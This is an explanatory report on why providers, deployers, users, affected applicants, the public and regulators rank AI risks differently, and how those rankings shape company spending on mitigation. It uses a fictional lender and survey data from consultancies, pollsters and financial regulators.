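# Whose ranking of AI risks decides what companies spend on safety

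## Who bears AI risks, who can reduce them, and what a risk ranking measures

An artificial intelligence (AI) risk is a possible harm from building or using an AI system, such as a wrong diagnosis, a leak of personal data or a biased hiring decision. Companies that use AI cannot work on every harm at once, so they rank them and spend money on the ones near the top. Customers, the public and government regulators often rank the harms differently. But the company usually holds the budget, so little money goes into preventing a harm it ranks low, however high other people rank it.

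A risk ranking is any ordering of AI risks by importance. The order depends on which question people answer and whose losses they count.

### The parties to a loan decision

An imaginary lender receives 20,000 personal loan applications a year. Its staff used to read each one. Now the lender buys a screening system from a software company, which trained the system on records of past loans. The system scores each applicant on how likely they are to repay. A loan officer sees the score and nearly always follows it.

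The software company is the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The EU's AI Act defines both terms in roughly this way (see the European Commission's *Article 3* page), and it does not count anyone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes as a deployer. The loan officer is the user. The applicant is an affected party, a term for anyone whom the use of an AI system can harm, whether or not they use it themselves. The applicant supplies the data and is affected by the result, but does not choose or operate the system. The regulator is a public authority that enforces the rules on lending, personal data or AI.

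People in the applicant's position are common in the records of AI harm. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, and found harm to members of the public in 39% of incidents, to users in 35% and to vulnerable individuals in 34%. One incident can fall into several of these groups. The paper used "the public" to mean people going about ordinary civic life with no real alternative, for instance while crossing a border or voting. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) looked at AI that produces text, images or sound, and found that most publicly reported incidents harmed people or organisations that were not interacting with the system. Examples include the unknowing subject of a deepfake image and a magazine that receives AI-written submissions without realising it. Both counts cover only reported harms,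 so they show that many non-users are affected but not what share of all harm they suffer.

One company can harm both people who can switch away from its products and people who can't. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes two incidents at Alphabet, Google's parent company, in November 2024. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, which threatened their revenue. An unhappy chatbot user can switch to another product, but a news outlet can't switch search engines on its readers' behalf.

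In the loan case, the power to prevent harm lies mainly with the provider and the lender. Only the provider decides what data to train on and how the model works. The lender decides whether to buy the system, how high to set the cut-off score, how often an officer may overrule it and what goes into a refusal letter. An applicant can check the form for mistakes, complain, or try another lender. Risks can also differ between two deployers of the same model. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image-recognition model. A hospital that uses it to diagnose skin cancer may harm patients if the model is less accurate on darker skin. A retailer that uses it to check returned goods may lose money to fraudsters who learn to fool it. Both control how they use the model but had no control over its training.

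### Risk, incident and mitigation

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes a voluntary guide to managing AI risks, uses nearly the same definition in *Framing Risk* (2023). Probability is the chance that the harm happens within a stated period. Severity is how bad the harm would be, including how many people it would affect and whether it could be undone.

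When a harm's probability and cost can both be estimated, multiplying them gives an expected loss. If a lender faces a 2% chance each year of a data breach that would cost it $5 million, its expected loss is $100,000 a year. If its AI system also wrongly turns down 200 reliable applicants a year from one part of town, and the lender forgoes $300 of profit on each, it loses $60,000 a year, so the breach ranks higher. But other people lose money too. If a breach would also cost customers $4 million, its expected loss rises to $180,000. If each wrongly refused applicant loses $1,500 by going without the car repair or training course the loan would have paid for, the refusals cost $360,000 in all. The refusals now rank higher because the ranking includes losses to customers and applicants, even though no probability has changed.

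Organisations also differ in how much risk they will accept. NIST calls this readiness to bear risk in pursuit of objectives "risk tolerance", and its guide does not prescribe a level.

A risk lies in the future, whereas an incident has already happened. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not is an AI hazard. If the lender leaves its applicant database open to the internet, that is a hazard, which becomes an incident once a thief copies the records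 and uses them. The AI Act also defines a narrower category, the "serious incident", with higher thresholds such as death or serious harm to health. This category includes breaches of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights, even when nobody is physically injured.

Mitigation is whatever makes a harm rarer or smaller. The lender could test the system's error rate in each district before switching it on, encrypt its records, or let a second officer review refusals. Mitigation spending includes the money and staff these steps require, and also the delay, since the lender goes without the new system during testing. Some risk, called residual risk, nearly always remains, and NIST notes that it falls directly on end users or on affected people and communities. Yet the same NIST guide reserves the most urgent attention for the risks that each organisation itself determines to be highest,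 even though other people bear much of the risk it leaves untreated.

### Four risks in five different orders

At least four things can go wrong at the lender. The scores may be too high or too low. Someone may steal applicants' data. The system may refuse members of one group more often than equally reliable applicants from another. And applicants may never learn why the lender refused them. The rankings below illustrate how each party could sensibly order these risks, and are not survey results.

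| Party | Highest | Second | Third | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider (software company) | Data breach | Wrong outputs | Unfair refusals | Unexplained refusals |
| Deployer (lender) | Wrong outputs | Data breach | Unfair refusals | Unexplained refusals |
| User (loan officer) | Wrong outputs | Unexplained refusals | Unfair refusals | Data breach |
| Affected non-user (refused applicant) | Unfair refusals | Unexplained refusals | Data breach | Wrong outputs |
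| Consumer regulator | Unfair refusals | Data breach | Unexplained refusals | Wrong outputs |

The lender ranks wrong outputs first because it loses money on every bad loan. The provider's customers bear those losses, but one security flaw in its product could affect every lender that bought it. The loan officer ranks unexplained refusals second because applicants want a reason and the officer has none to give. An applicant worries less about wrong approvals and wrong refusals in general than about a pattern of refusals against people like her, since some errors get people loans. She cares about the missing explanation partly because she can't correct a mistake she hasn't seen.

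Regulators with different duties may rank the risks differently. A consumer regulator has a legal duty to protect borrowers, and a breach could hurt thousands of them at once. A banking supervisor's job is to keep lenders solvent, so it might well rank wrong outputs first, as the lender does.

### Relevance, worry and total harm

Another difficulty is that surveys measure different things. Some measure whether respondents consider a risk relevant to their organisation, others whether it worries them, and a few how much harm they expect it to do to everyone.

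The lender's risk manager could answer each question differently without contradicting herself. She might rate a data breach as most relevant because the firm stores bank details, but worry most about wrong outputs because defaults rose last quarter. She might name AI-made disinformation as the greatest harm to the whole country, though her firm plays no part in it. Her answer about relevance depends on how well a risk fits the organisation's business. Her answer about worry reflects whatever has her attention, including recent news and how much control she feels she has. Only her answer about total harm is an estimate that later events could, at least in principle, confirm or refute.

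The effect appears even among specialists. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), overreliance on AI ranked eighth among experts' top concerns but 20th by severity, though only those with expertise in the risk were asked about its severity. A gap between a company survey and a public survey may therefore reflect disagreement or a difference in the questions. None of the three questions measures what an organisation spends. A firm may rate a risk as highly relevant and spend nothing on it because the available fix is expensive or because it expects somebody else to pay for the damage.

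### A common list of 24 risk types

Comparison also requires a shared vocabulary. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, point out that "privacy" can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. To address this, they gathered existing lists of AI risks and sorted the entries. The 2026 version of the Repository, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), holds 1,725 entries from 74 documents, sorted into 24 types under seven broad domains.

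The lender's troubles fit the list fairly well. Wrong scores come under "lack of capability or robustness", the stolen data under "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", and unexplained refusals under "lack of transparency or interpretability". Unfair refusals could come under "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation", which covers unequal treatment of groups, or "unequal performance across groups", which covers systems that are less accurate for some groups. Other types have no counterpart at the lender, such as "competitive dynamics", the danger that developers or states racing each other will release unsafe systems. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* page briefly describes every type.

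The earlier frameworks that Slattery and colleagues collected covered eight of the 24 types of risk on average, and the broadest covered 20. A company that uses one of them as its checklist may leave out most of the types before it ranks anything.

The Repository does not rank risks. It records neither likelihood nor severity, and the number of frameworks that mention a type of risk does not measure how much damage it does. Slattery and colleagues have also not formally tested whether outsiders would sort a new risk into the same type as they would. The Repository is useful as a common set of categories. Researchers have since applied its 24 types to expert judgements, to the public documents of 200 large companies, and to AI incidents alongside companies' financial filings, so readers can trace one type of risk across these kinds of evidence.

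### Why the rankings differ

Parties that answer the same question about the same list of risks may still disagree for three reasons: they have different information, different exposure to the loss, or different values.

The parties start with different information. The provider has the test results, the lender has the repayment records, and the applicant knows that she has never missed a payment. NIST warns that a developer's risk measures may not match those of the organisation that deploys the system, that developers may not be open about them, and that deployers may not recognise risks specific to their own use. The lender finds out when someone it accepted fails to repay, but never whether someone it refused would have repaid, so its accounts don't show which refusals were mistakes. These mistakes may also go largely unrecorded elsewhere. The OECD's incident monitor draws on news reports,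 and an applicant who doesn't know why she was refused has no story to take to a newspaper. The OECD acknowledges in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that the monitor probably captures only a subset of cases.

Exposure describes who bears the harm from a risk. The lender could know exactly how many reliable applicants it turns away and still rank unfair refusals third, because those applicants bear most of the harm. More data would not change that ranking, but a fine, a lawsuit or a loss of customers might, and a formal model of company spending can show by how much.

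People who agree on the facts and on who loses what can still disagree about what matters because their values differ. They may disagree about whether a lender should accept slightly less accurate scores so that two groups get equal treatment, or whether it owes an applicant a reason even when the reason would change nothing. Official lists also reflect value choices. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) now carries a notice that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Misinformation is one of the seven domains in the MIT Repository, and environmental harm is one of its 24 types. Deleting a subject from a guide changes which harms the guide prompts a company to consider, but doesn't make the harm less likely.

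A thought experiment helps to separate the three. First, the lender and the applicant get all the same facts, which shows how far their rankings converge. Then the lender has to pay the applicant's losses in full. Any remaining disagreement is about values. Real cases are messier, because someone has to decide what counts as a loss before anyone can pay for it, and putting a price on an unexplained refusal is already a value judgement.

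Each reason calls for a different remedy. Better information will not change the behavior of a company that already understands the harm but does not pay for it, and a larger fine does little about a harm that nobody has detected. The following sections examine whether complaints, consumer panels, liability and compulsory incident reporting each change what a company knows, what it pays when others are harmed, or whose values count.

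## How deploying companies rank AI risks and which ones they pay to reduce

The consulting firm McKinsey and the AI Index, a yearly collection of AI statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), have twice asked companies which AI risks they consider relevant and which they are working to reduce. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports that about 500 organisations from various industries and regions answered the latest round between December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment decisions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the results for each risk and dates them to 2025. The survey has no responses from China.

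The imaginary lender's risk manager would have filled in this questionnaire, but the loan officer and the refused applicant would never have seen it. The answers are also self-reported, often by people who run the programmes they describe.

McKinsey sells advice on managing AI, so it gains when companies conclude that they are doing too little. Other consultancies that publish surveys in this field have the same incentive, including EY, which has compared executives' concerns with consumers'. That incentive is a good reason to check the firms' commentary against their survey percentages, though only a weak reason to doubt the percentages themselves.

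### Fifteen risks, from inaccuracy to political stability

The first two columns of figures below give shares of respondents. The last divides the second figure by the first.

| Risk | Consider it relevant | Actively mitigate it | Mitigate ÷ relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 96% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 85% |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | 84% |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | 81% |
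| Intellectual property infringement | 51% | 40% | 78% |
| Autonomous or unintended system actions | 44% | 29% | 66% |
| Organisational reputation | 37% | 29% | 78% |
| Explainability | 36% | 23% | 64% |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% | 73% |
| Resource misuse | 27% | 18% | 67% |
| Job displacement | 16% | 11% | 69% |
| Environmental impact | 14% | 6% | 43% |
| National security | 12% | 6% | 50% |
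| Physical safety | 7% | 5% | 71% |
| Political stability | 4% | 3% | 75% |

The risks near the top can cost the company money directly. An inaccurate system makes bad decisions for its owner, a security breach stops work, and breaking a rule can bring a fine. The five risks at the bottom mostly harm workers, neighbours and the public.

Privacy and reputation are exceptions to this pattern. Privacy ranks fourth, although the people whose data leaks suffer much of the harm. Damage to reputation falls entirely on the company, yet only 37% of respondents consider it relevant, perhaps because they already count it as a consequence of the other risks.

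Companies may also rank some risks low because those risks don't apply to them. Nearly every AI system can be inaccurate, but few can injure anyone, so a firm that uses AI to sort invoices may be right to call physical safety irrelevant. The table therefore can't show on its own that companies neglect the risks at the bottom. Showing that would require evidence of how much harm each risk does, and to whom.

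### What the ratio can and cannot show

The ratio of respondents who report mitigating a risk to those who consider it relevant gives a rough idea of how often action follows concern. The two groups are almost equal in size for inaccuracy, but for environmental impact, fewer than half as many respondents report mitigating the risk as consider it relevant.

A company may leave a risk unmitigated because it does not consider the risk relevant, or because it considers it relevant but does not act. About 12 times as many organisations mitigate inaccuracy as mitigate environmental impact, partly because 5.3 times as many consider inaccuracy relevant and partly because the ratio of organisations mitigating the risk to those considering it relevant is 2.2 times as high for inaccuracy. For cybersecurity and fairness, the same ratios are 85% and 73%, so relevance accounts for nearly all of the difference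 in mitigation, with 2.8 times as many organisations working on cybersecurity. Most companies that do nothing about fairness probably never considered it relevant. If so, a campaign to make companies act on the risks they already recognise would do little for fairness.

A risk can have a high ratio and still get little attention. Political stability has a ratio of 75%, slightly above that of fairness, but only 4% of respondents consider it relevant and 3% work on it. In a sample of 500, that is 20 people and 15 people, and rounding alone could put the true ratio anywhere from about 56% to 100%.

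The ratio also does not measure the share of concerned companies that act. In the 2024 round, 6% of respondents considered physical safety relevant and 9% said they mitigated it, a ratio of 150%. Some organisations evidently work on risks they do not call relevant, perhaps because a safety law or a customer's contract requires it. The companies that mitigate a risk therefore overlap with those that consider it relevant, but are not a subset of them.

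Most importantly for spending, the survey counts every organisation that ticks "actively mitigated" equally, whether the respondent means a team of 40 engineers or a paragraph in a staff handbook.

McKinsey calls the gap between concern and action especially pronounced for intellectual property (11 percentage points) and privacy (10 points). The gaps are larger for unintended system actions (15 points) and explainability (13 points), two risks that are technically hard to reduce. An AI agent, which plans and carries out several steps by itself, can go wrong in ways that its owner did not think to test.

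Respondents' answers about obstacles suggest that difficulty may explain part of the gap. Stanford HAI reports that 59% named gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle to responsible-AI measures, the practices meant to make AI safe, fair and dependable. Another 48% named limited resources or budget, 41% uncertainty about regulation and 38% technical limits. Only 14% named a lack of support from executives. But respondents answered for responsible AI as a whole, so the figures don't show whether a company that secures its servers but doesn't test for unfairness lacks the knowledge to test or chooses not to pay for it.

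### Changes since 2024

Inaccuracy rose the most between the two rounds. The share of respondents who consider it relevant rose from 60% to 74%, and the share who mitigate it rose from 55% to 71%. In 2024 inaccuracy tied with privacy for third place, behind cybersecurity and compliance. Cybersecurity also rose, from 66% to 72% on relevance and from 53% to 61% on mitigation.

The share of organisations that considered fairness a relevant risk fell from 34% to 30%, and the share working to mitigate it fell from 29% to 22%, so the ratio of mitigation to relevance dropped from 85% to 73%. Relevance also fell by eight percentage points for reputation, six each for privacy and intellectual property, and four each for explainability and job displacement. It fell by two points for environmental impact, but the share of organisations working on that risk rose from 4% to 6%.

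Some of these changes are too small to mean much. If each round had been a random sample of 500 organisations, a change of less than about six points in a percentage near 50% could easily be chance. The rise for inaccuracy is far larger than six points, but the four-point fall in the relevance of fairness is smaller, and the seven-point fall in its mitigation is only just larger. The organisations were not a random sample, and a different mix of firms could also shift the figures. In the latest round, McKinsey and the AI Index added two risks to the list, unintended system actions and resource misuse, which may have drawn some answers away from older items.

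The causes are uncertain too. Between the two rounds, the White House told NIST to drop diversity, equity and inclusion, and some US firms may have adjusted their priorities in response. Companies also began to let AI agents act on their own, which makes a wrong output more expensive. Both explanations are plausible, but the published results don't test either.

### Which department owns the work

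The department in charge of AI governance influences which risks seem normal to work on. An information security team looks for intruders, while a customer service team hears complaints. Respondents named the function with primary responsibility as follows.

| Function | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Information security | 21% | 21% |
| Risk and compliance | 13% | 19% |
| AI-specific governance roles | 14% | 17% |
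| Data and analytics | 17% | 13% |
| Engineering | 10% | 8% |
| Legal | 7% | 6% |
| Internal audit or ethics | 4% | 5% |
| No function primarily responsible | 9% | 5% |
| Customer care | 2% | 1% |

In 46% of organisations the work now belongs to information security, risk and compliance, or legal staff, whose usual job is to protect the company from attackers, regulators and lawsuits. In 1% it belongs to customer care. This fits the order of the risks in the first table, but it does not show whether the ranking or the assignment came first, since a company that already worries most about breaches will naturally give the work to the people who handle them.

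Fewer organisations now have nobody in charge of responsible AI. McKinsey found that organisations with no clear owner averaged 1.8 on its four-level scale of responsible-AI maturity, against 2.6 for those that gave the job to AI governance roles or to internal audit and ethics teams. But McKinsey designed the scale, and organisations score higher partly for having formal structures.

A widely repeated figure for the growth of AI governance roles is wrong. The AI Index's summary puts that growth at 17% in 2025, and Zweifel-Keegan repeats the figure as evidence that the profession is maturing fast in *A view from DC*, a column for the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals. The underlying chart shows the share of organisations that give such roles primary responsibility rising from 14% to 17%, and does not count jobs.

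### Budgets by company size

Respondents also estimated how much their organisations would invest in responsible AI, including specialist staff, technical systems and legal services. These estimates rose steeply with company size.

| Annual revenue | Expect to invest under $5 million |
|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 80% |
| $1–10 billion | 59% |
| $10–30 billion | 44% |
| $30 billion or more | 18% |

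Among companies in the largest group, 41% expected to invest at least $25 million and 22% at least $50 million, though these are plans that companies can easily cut in a bad year. The largest companies may well be spending less relative to their revenue. For example, a firm with revenue of $40 billion that invests $50 million would spend about 0.13% of it, while a firm with revenue of $500 million that invests $2 million would spend 0.4%. A lower percentage does not prove that a large company takes less care, because it can spread the cost of one testing team over many systems.

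McKinsey argues that responsible-AI investment pays for itself and is "not a tax on innovation", because organisations that invest $25 million or more report higher maturity and are far more likely to attribute over 5% of their operating profit to AI. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. Companies that can spend $25 million on responsible AI are mostly very large, and they differ from small companies in many other ways. Earning a lot from AI may also lead a company to spend more on responsible AI, since it has more systems to look after and more money for doing it.

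A later and larger McKinsey survey has the same difficulty. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 and identified 92 "high performers", who attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and call its value significant. These respondents report mitigating more risks than others do. They are especially likely to mitigate attacks that exploit technical weaknesses and unauthorised or unintended actions by AI, both of which can disrupt the company's own operations.

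The benefits companies report from their responsible-AI policies are also mostly commercial. In a survey by McKinsey and the AI Index, 36% of respondents said these policies had improved business operations, 30% said they had increased customer trust, and a quarter said they had reduced incidents. Only about 8% of organisations reported having had an AI incident, so most would have had few recorded cases to reduce.

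None of these sources breaks down spending by risk, so spending on fairness can't be compared with spending on cybersecurity. The AI Index gives responsible-AI budgets by company size, and Tinkoff and colleagues report that AI takes up more than 10% of the technology budget at 28% of organisations. The nearest substitute is the share of organisations that mitigate each risk, but it is a poor measure because it ignores how much they spend. A bank that spends $10 million on securing its AI systems and $50,000 on a fairness check would count once under each risk.

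### How a regulator's priority becomes a compliance risk

Regulatory compliance ranks third in the survey, both in how many companies recognise it as a risk and in how many work to mitigate it. The other 14 risks are types of harm, whereas with compliance a company fears the penalty for breaking a rule on a subject such as privacy, discrimination or safety.

The laws and standards that respondents say influence their decisions cover many of those subjects. Respondents cite the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) most often, at 60%, followed by the EU AI Act at 43%. ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard for managing AI systems, influences 36%, and NIST's risk guide, also voluntary, influences 33%. A US presidential executive order on AI influences 21%, and the OECD's AI principles influence 16%. Only 12% report no influence from any of them.

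The survey figures do not settle whether regulation matters more or less than before. McKinsey sees a shift away from compliance as a motive, because some frameworks have lost influence. The share of respondents citing GDPR fell from 65% to 60%, and the share citing the OECD principles fell from 21% to 16%. But the share citing the AI Act rose from 41% to 43%, and the share reporting no regulatory influence fell from 17%. That last fall is doubtful evidence, because the ISO standard and the NIST guide were new options and gave respondents two more chances to name something.

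The imaginary lender shows how a regulator's concern enters a company's budget. Its 200 wrong refusals a year cost it $60,000 and cost the applicants $300,000. Suppose a new law forbids unfair refusals, and the lender's lawyers estimate a 5% chance each year of a $2 million fine. That adds an expected loss of $100,000 a year, which the lender lists under compliance in its accounts, even if nobody there has changed their mind about fairness.

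What the lender buys with its compliance money depends on what the regulator checks. Suppose it has two options:

- **Better records.** For $20,000 a year it can document its decisions thoroughly, which cuts the chance of a fine from 5% to 1%. That saves $80,000.
- **Fewer wrong refusals.** For $70,000 a year it can test and correct the system, which halves both the wrong refusals and the chance of a fine. That saves $30,000 in profit and $50,000 in expected fines.

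Either option is worth the cost on its own, but the records are better value. Once the lender has them, correcting the system would save it only $40,000, because little risk of a fine remains. So it buys the records and keeps refusing the same 200 people. Correcting the system would have saved applicants another $150,000 a year, but the lender doesn't count that. If the regulator ignored the records and tested refusal rates directly, the records would save the lender nothing, and it would correct the system.

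This relabelling also makes the survey results harder to interpret. A lender that tests for discrimination because the law requires it could tick compliance, fairness or both, so the 22% who report mitigating fairness risks may leave out some companies that do the work under another name. The answers about GDPR are weak evidence of this, since 60% of respondents say it influences their decisions on responsible AI but only 54% consider privacy a relevant risk. The evidence is weak because GDPR covers more than privacy in the narrow sense.

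### What public surveys of financial firms add

Public authorities have no consulting services to sell, so their surveys are a useful check on those from firms that do. One of the main series is run in the UK by the Bank of England, which is the central bank, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial firms treat customers and markets. They survey the firms they regulate. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth edition, after those of 2019, 2022 and 2024. Firms had until 31 July to respond, according to *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) by the law firm Burges Salmon. The results came out on 26 October and put AI adoption at 86%, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026).

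*AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports, citing the Financial Times, that 80% of the firms surveyed have deployed AI agents but only 2% give them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expect agents to execute trades within a year. Banks and funds such as JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions by itself. Limiting AI's autonomy also counts as mitigation spending, and in this case the firm itself would be the first to lose money on a bad trade.

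Firms know much less about the systems they buy. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the systems that firms consider most important (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). According to 凤凰网, only 24% of firms say they understand these systems in depth, and 81% rely mainly on the supplier's own assurances. A lender in that position might rank unfair refusals low only because it has never seen the evidence. A bigger budget would help only if the lender spent it on independent testing or better access.

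The UK sample is small, at about 100 firms that completed the whole questionnaire, and those firms probably use AI more than most. The UK Government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* compares two earlier surveys. In a government survey from early 2025, 21% of finance and real estate firms had adopted AI, compared with around 75% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The two surveys covered different kinds of firm, and large firms adopt AI at more than twice the rate of small ones. Firms may also present themselves carefully when their own supervisor asks the questions.

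*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) gives a broader ranking. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research centre, ran the survey behind it with the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and other public institutions. Of the 352 financial firms that responded, about 340 answered the questions on risk. Among those, 74% cited data privacy, 70% false or unreliable outputs, 55% the loss of human oversight and 50% attacks that use AI. The exclusion of people from financial services, at 10%, and climate and resource risks, at 7%, were near the bottom. Finance firms ranked privacy higher than McKinsey's mixed sample did, but the risks at the top and bottom of the two lists are similar.

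How often firms cite bias as a risk depends a good deal on how the question is worded. In the Cambridge survey, 42% of firms cited "algorithmic bias and fairness failures" from a list of technical risks, but only 27% cited "consumer protection and bias" from a list of risks to the financial system.

The oddest result was for explainability, where only 37% of the financial firms cited opaque models as a risk but 50% said they use methods for explaining what their models do. In McKinsey's sample, as is usual, more respondents considered explainability relevant (36%) than mitigated it (23%). The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance points out that financial firms must often be able to tell a regulator why they refused a loan, so many may use these methods because a supervisor expects it. Engineers also use them to find faults in a model.

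The explanations may not reach the people who want them. Of the AI vendors in the survey, 52% said their financial clients had little or no expertise in explanation methods, and the tools generally require technical training to interpret. A lender could show a tool's output to a supervisor and still send the applicant a letter that gives no reason she can act on.

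## How users, the public, experts and regulators rank the same risks

Executives worry less about AI than consumers do, according to the consulting firm EY. Its press release *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025) puts average concern across a range of AI issues at 53% among consumers, 38% among chief executives and between 23% and 28% in other senior roles. EY surveyed 975 executives in 21 countries in March and April 2025, all with some responsibility for AI at companies with revenue above $1 billion. Of these executives, 63% thought they were well aligned with consumers.

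These averages show how much each group worries, but not how it ranks the risks. Suppose 70% of the imaginary lender's customers worry about stolen data, 50% about wrong decisions and 40% about unfair ones, an average of 53%. If the figures for its managers are 35%, 25% and 20%, their average is 27%, but they rank the risks in the same order as the customers. If the managers' figures are instead 20%, 25% and 35%, their average is still 27%, but their ranking is reversed.

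The release compares consumers and executives on only two individual concerns. Among consumers, 58% worried that organisations fail to hold themselves accountable for harmful uses of AI, and 52% worried that organisations break AI rules and policies. Among executives, the figure was 23% for both. Neither comparison shows how consumers rank privacy, errors and unfairness against each other.

Even the difference in level of concern is uncertain. The consumer figures come from a separate EY study, and executives asked about broken rules may think of their own company, while consumers think of companies in general. EY, like McKinsey, also has a commercial interest in finding a wide gap. The 63% of executives may be less mistaken than EY implies, because their answer covered the use of AI as well as perceptions of it. The two groups gave similar answers about uses. For example, 63% of consumers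 and 57% of executives valued AI for automating routine tasks.

Among executives, chief executives came closest to consumers in their level of concern. Their average was 15 points below the consumers' and 10 points above that of the next most concerned role. They also had less faith in their companies' safeguards than other executives did. Only 18% said their organisation had strong controls for fairness and bias, compared with 33% of executives overall.

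### Job loss, misinformation and bias

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on how people rank risks because it compares two groups' answers about the same list of concerns. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation that takes no policy positions, surveyed 5,410 US adults from 12 to 18 August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts from 14 August to 31 October 2024. Pew recruits its public panel by randomly sampling home addresses. It found the experts among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, and their answers represent only those who replied.

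The table shows the share of each group that was extremely or very concerned about four of the risks.

| Risk | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |

The two groups were equally worried about bias and almost equally worried about inaccurate information, but they ranked the four risks differently. Experts put bias a clear second and job loss last. The public's last three risks were effectively tied. The public also worried more than the experts about impersonation and the misuse of personal data, although about two-thirds of experts were highly concerned about impersonation and 60% about data misuse.

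Part of the gap on jobs comes from different forecasts. In the same surveys, 64% of the public but only 39% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years. Dividing the share who worry about job loss by the share who expect it gives 88% for the public and 64% for the experts. If those ratios stayed the same and both groups made the same forecast, the gap in worry would shrink from 31 points to between 9 and 15. This estimate is rough, since a person can worry about job losses without expecting them, but it suggests that better information would not remove all of the disagreement.

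The rest of the difference may reflect the two groups' different exposure to AI. Among experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. But experts were more pessimistic about truck driving, with 62% expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public.

Few deployers in the McKinsey survey considered job displacement relevant. A company that replaces staff with AI saves their wages, so it has little reason to count their lost jobs among its own risks.

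More recent polls confirm that Americans are uneasy about AI, but don't settle how they rank its risks. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026, in which 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure and 63% said AI was advancing too quickly. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens from 17 February to 20 March, in which 41% of those with jobs were worried about losing work or hours to AI and 49% of the whole sample opposed new data centres in their area. The 71% and 41% figures don't show that Americans rank privacy above work, because the first counts adults who made a prediction about personal information and the second counts workers who feared for their own jobs or hours.

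American opinion also doesn't reliably show what people in other countries think. In a 2025 poll of 23,216 adults in 30 countries by the research firm Ipsos, cited by Stanford HAI, 40% of respondents said AI would make their jobs better, compared with 33% in the US.

### Practitioners worry less, but about similar things

A smaller study more directly separates how concerned people are from how they rank their concerns. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 76 AI practitioners in academia and industry with 212 members of the public, using answers collected in 2025. Among the public, 83% thought AI's current effect on society was negative, compared with 46% of practitioners. Yet the two groups picked similar areas when marking where AI does more harm than good. They viewed its effect on the reliability of information most negatively.

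The public and practitioners disagreed more sharply about copyright. Among the public, 90% opposed letting companies train AI on copyrighted material without explicit consent, and 4% were in favour. Among practitioners, 64% were opposed and 31% in favour. Loakman and Lin point to a possible conflict of interest, since practitioners can work faster, and perhaps earn more, if they don't have to ask permission, while the people whose work is used for training lose out.

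Loakman and Lin used a convenience sample, recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a website where people exchange survey answers. Most respondents were European, and 30% of the public group worked in technology. The practitioners build or study AI, which makes them closer to the software company in the loan example than to the lender. The study is therefore better evidence that two groups can rank risks in the same order but rate them at different levels than of how large the difference is.

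### What users notice, and who is missing from the surveys

Users of AI notice some kinds of failure much more readily than others. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) tested this with 960 US participants in August 2025 for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. They wrote 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot, two for each of 12 ways generative AI can fail, and asked eight specialists to check them. Each participant read one scenario in one of two versions. The first gave only the task, such as finding a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy, and the participant suggested what could go wrong. The second also described the failure, such as a recipe that includes a cereal containing nuts, and the participant judged how likely it was.

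In the first version, 28% of answers described a poor or unsatisfactory output and 27% described a hallucination, in which an AI system states something made up as fact. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use or how developers collect and use data, though both are common in publicly reported incidents. Unlike a bad answer, the source of the training data isn't visible to users.

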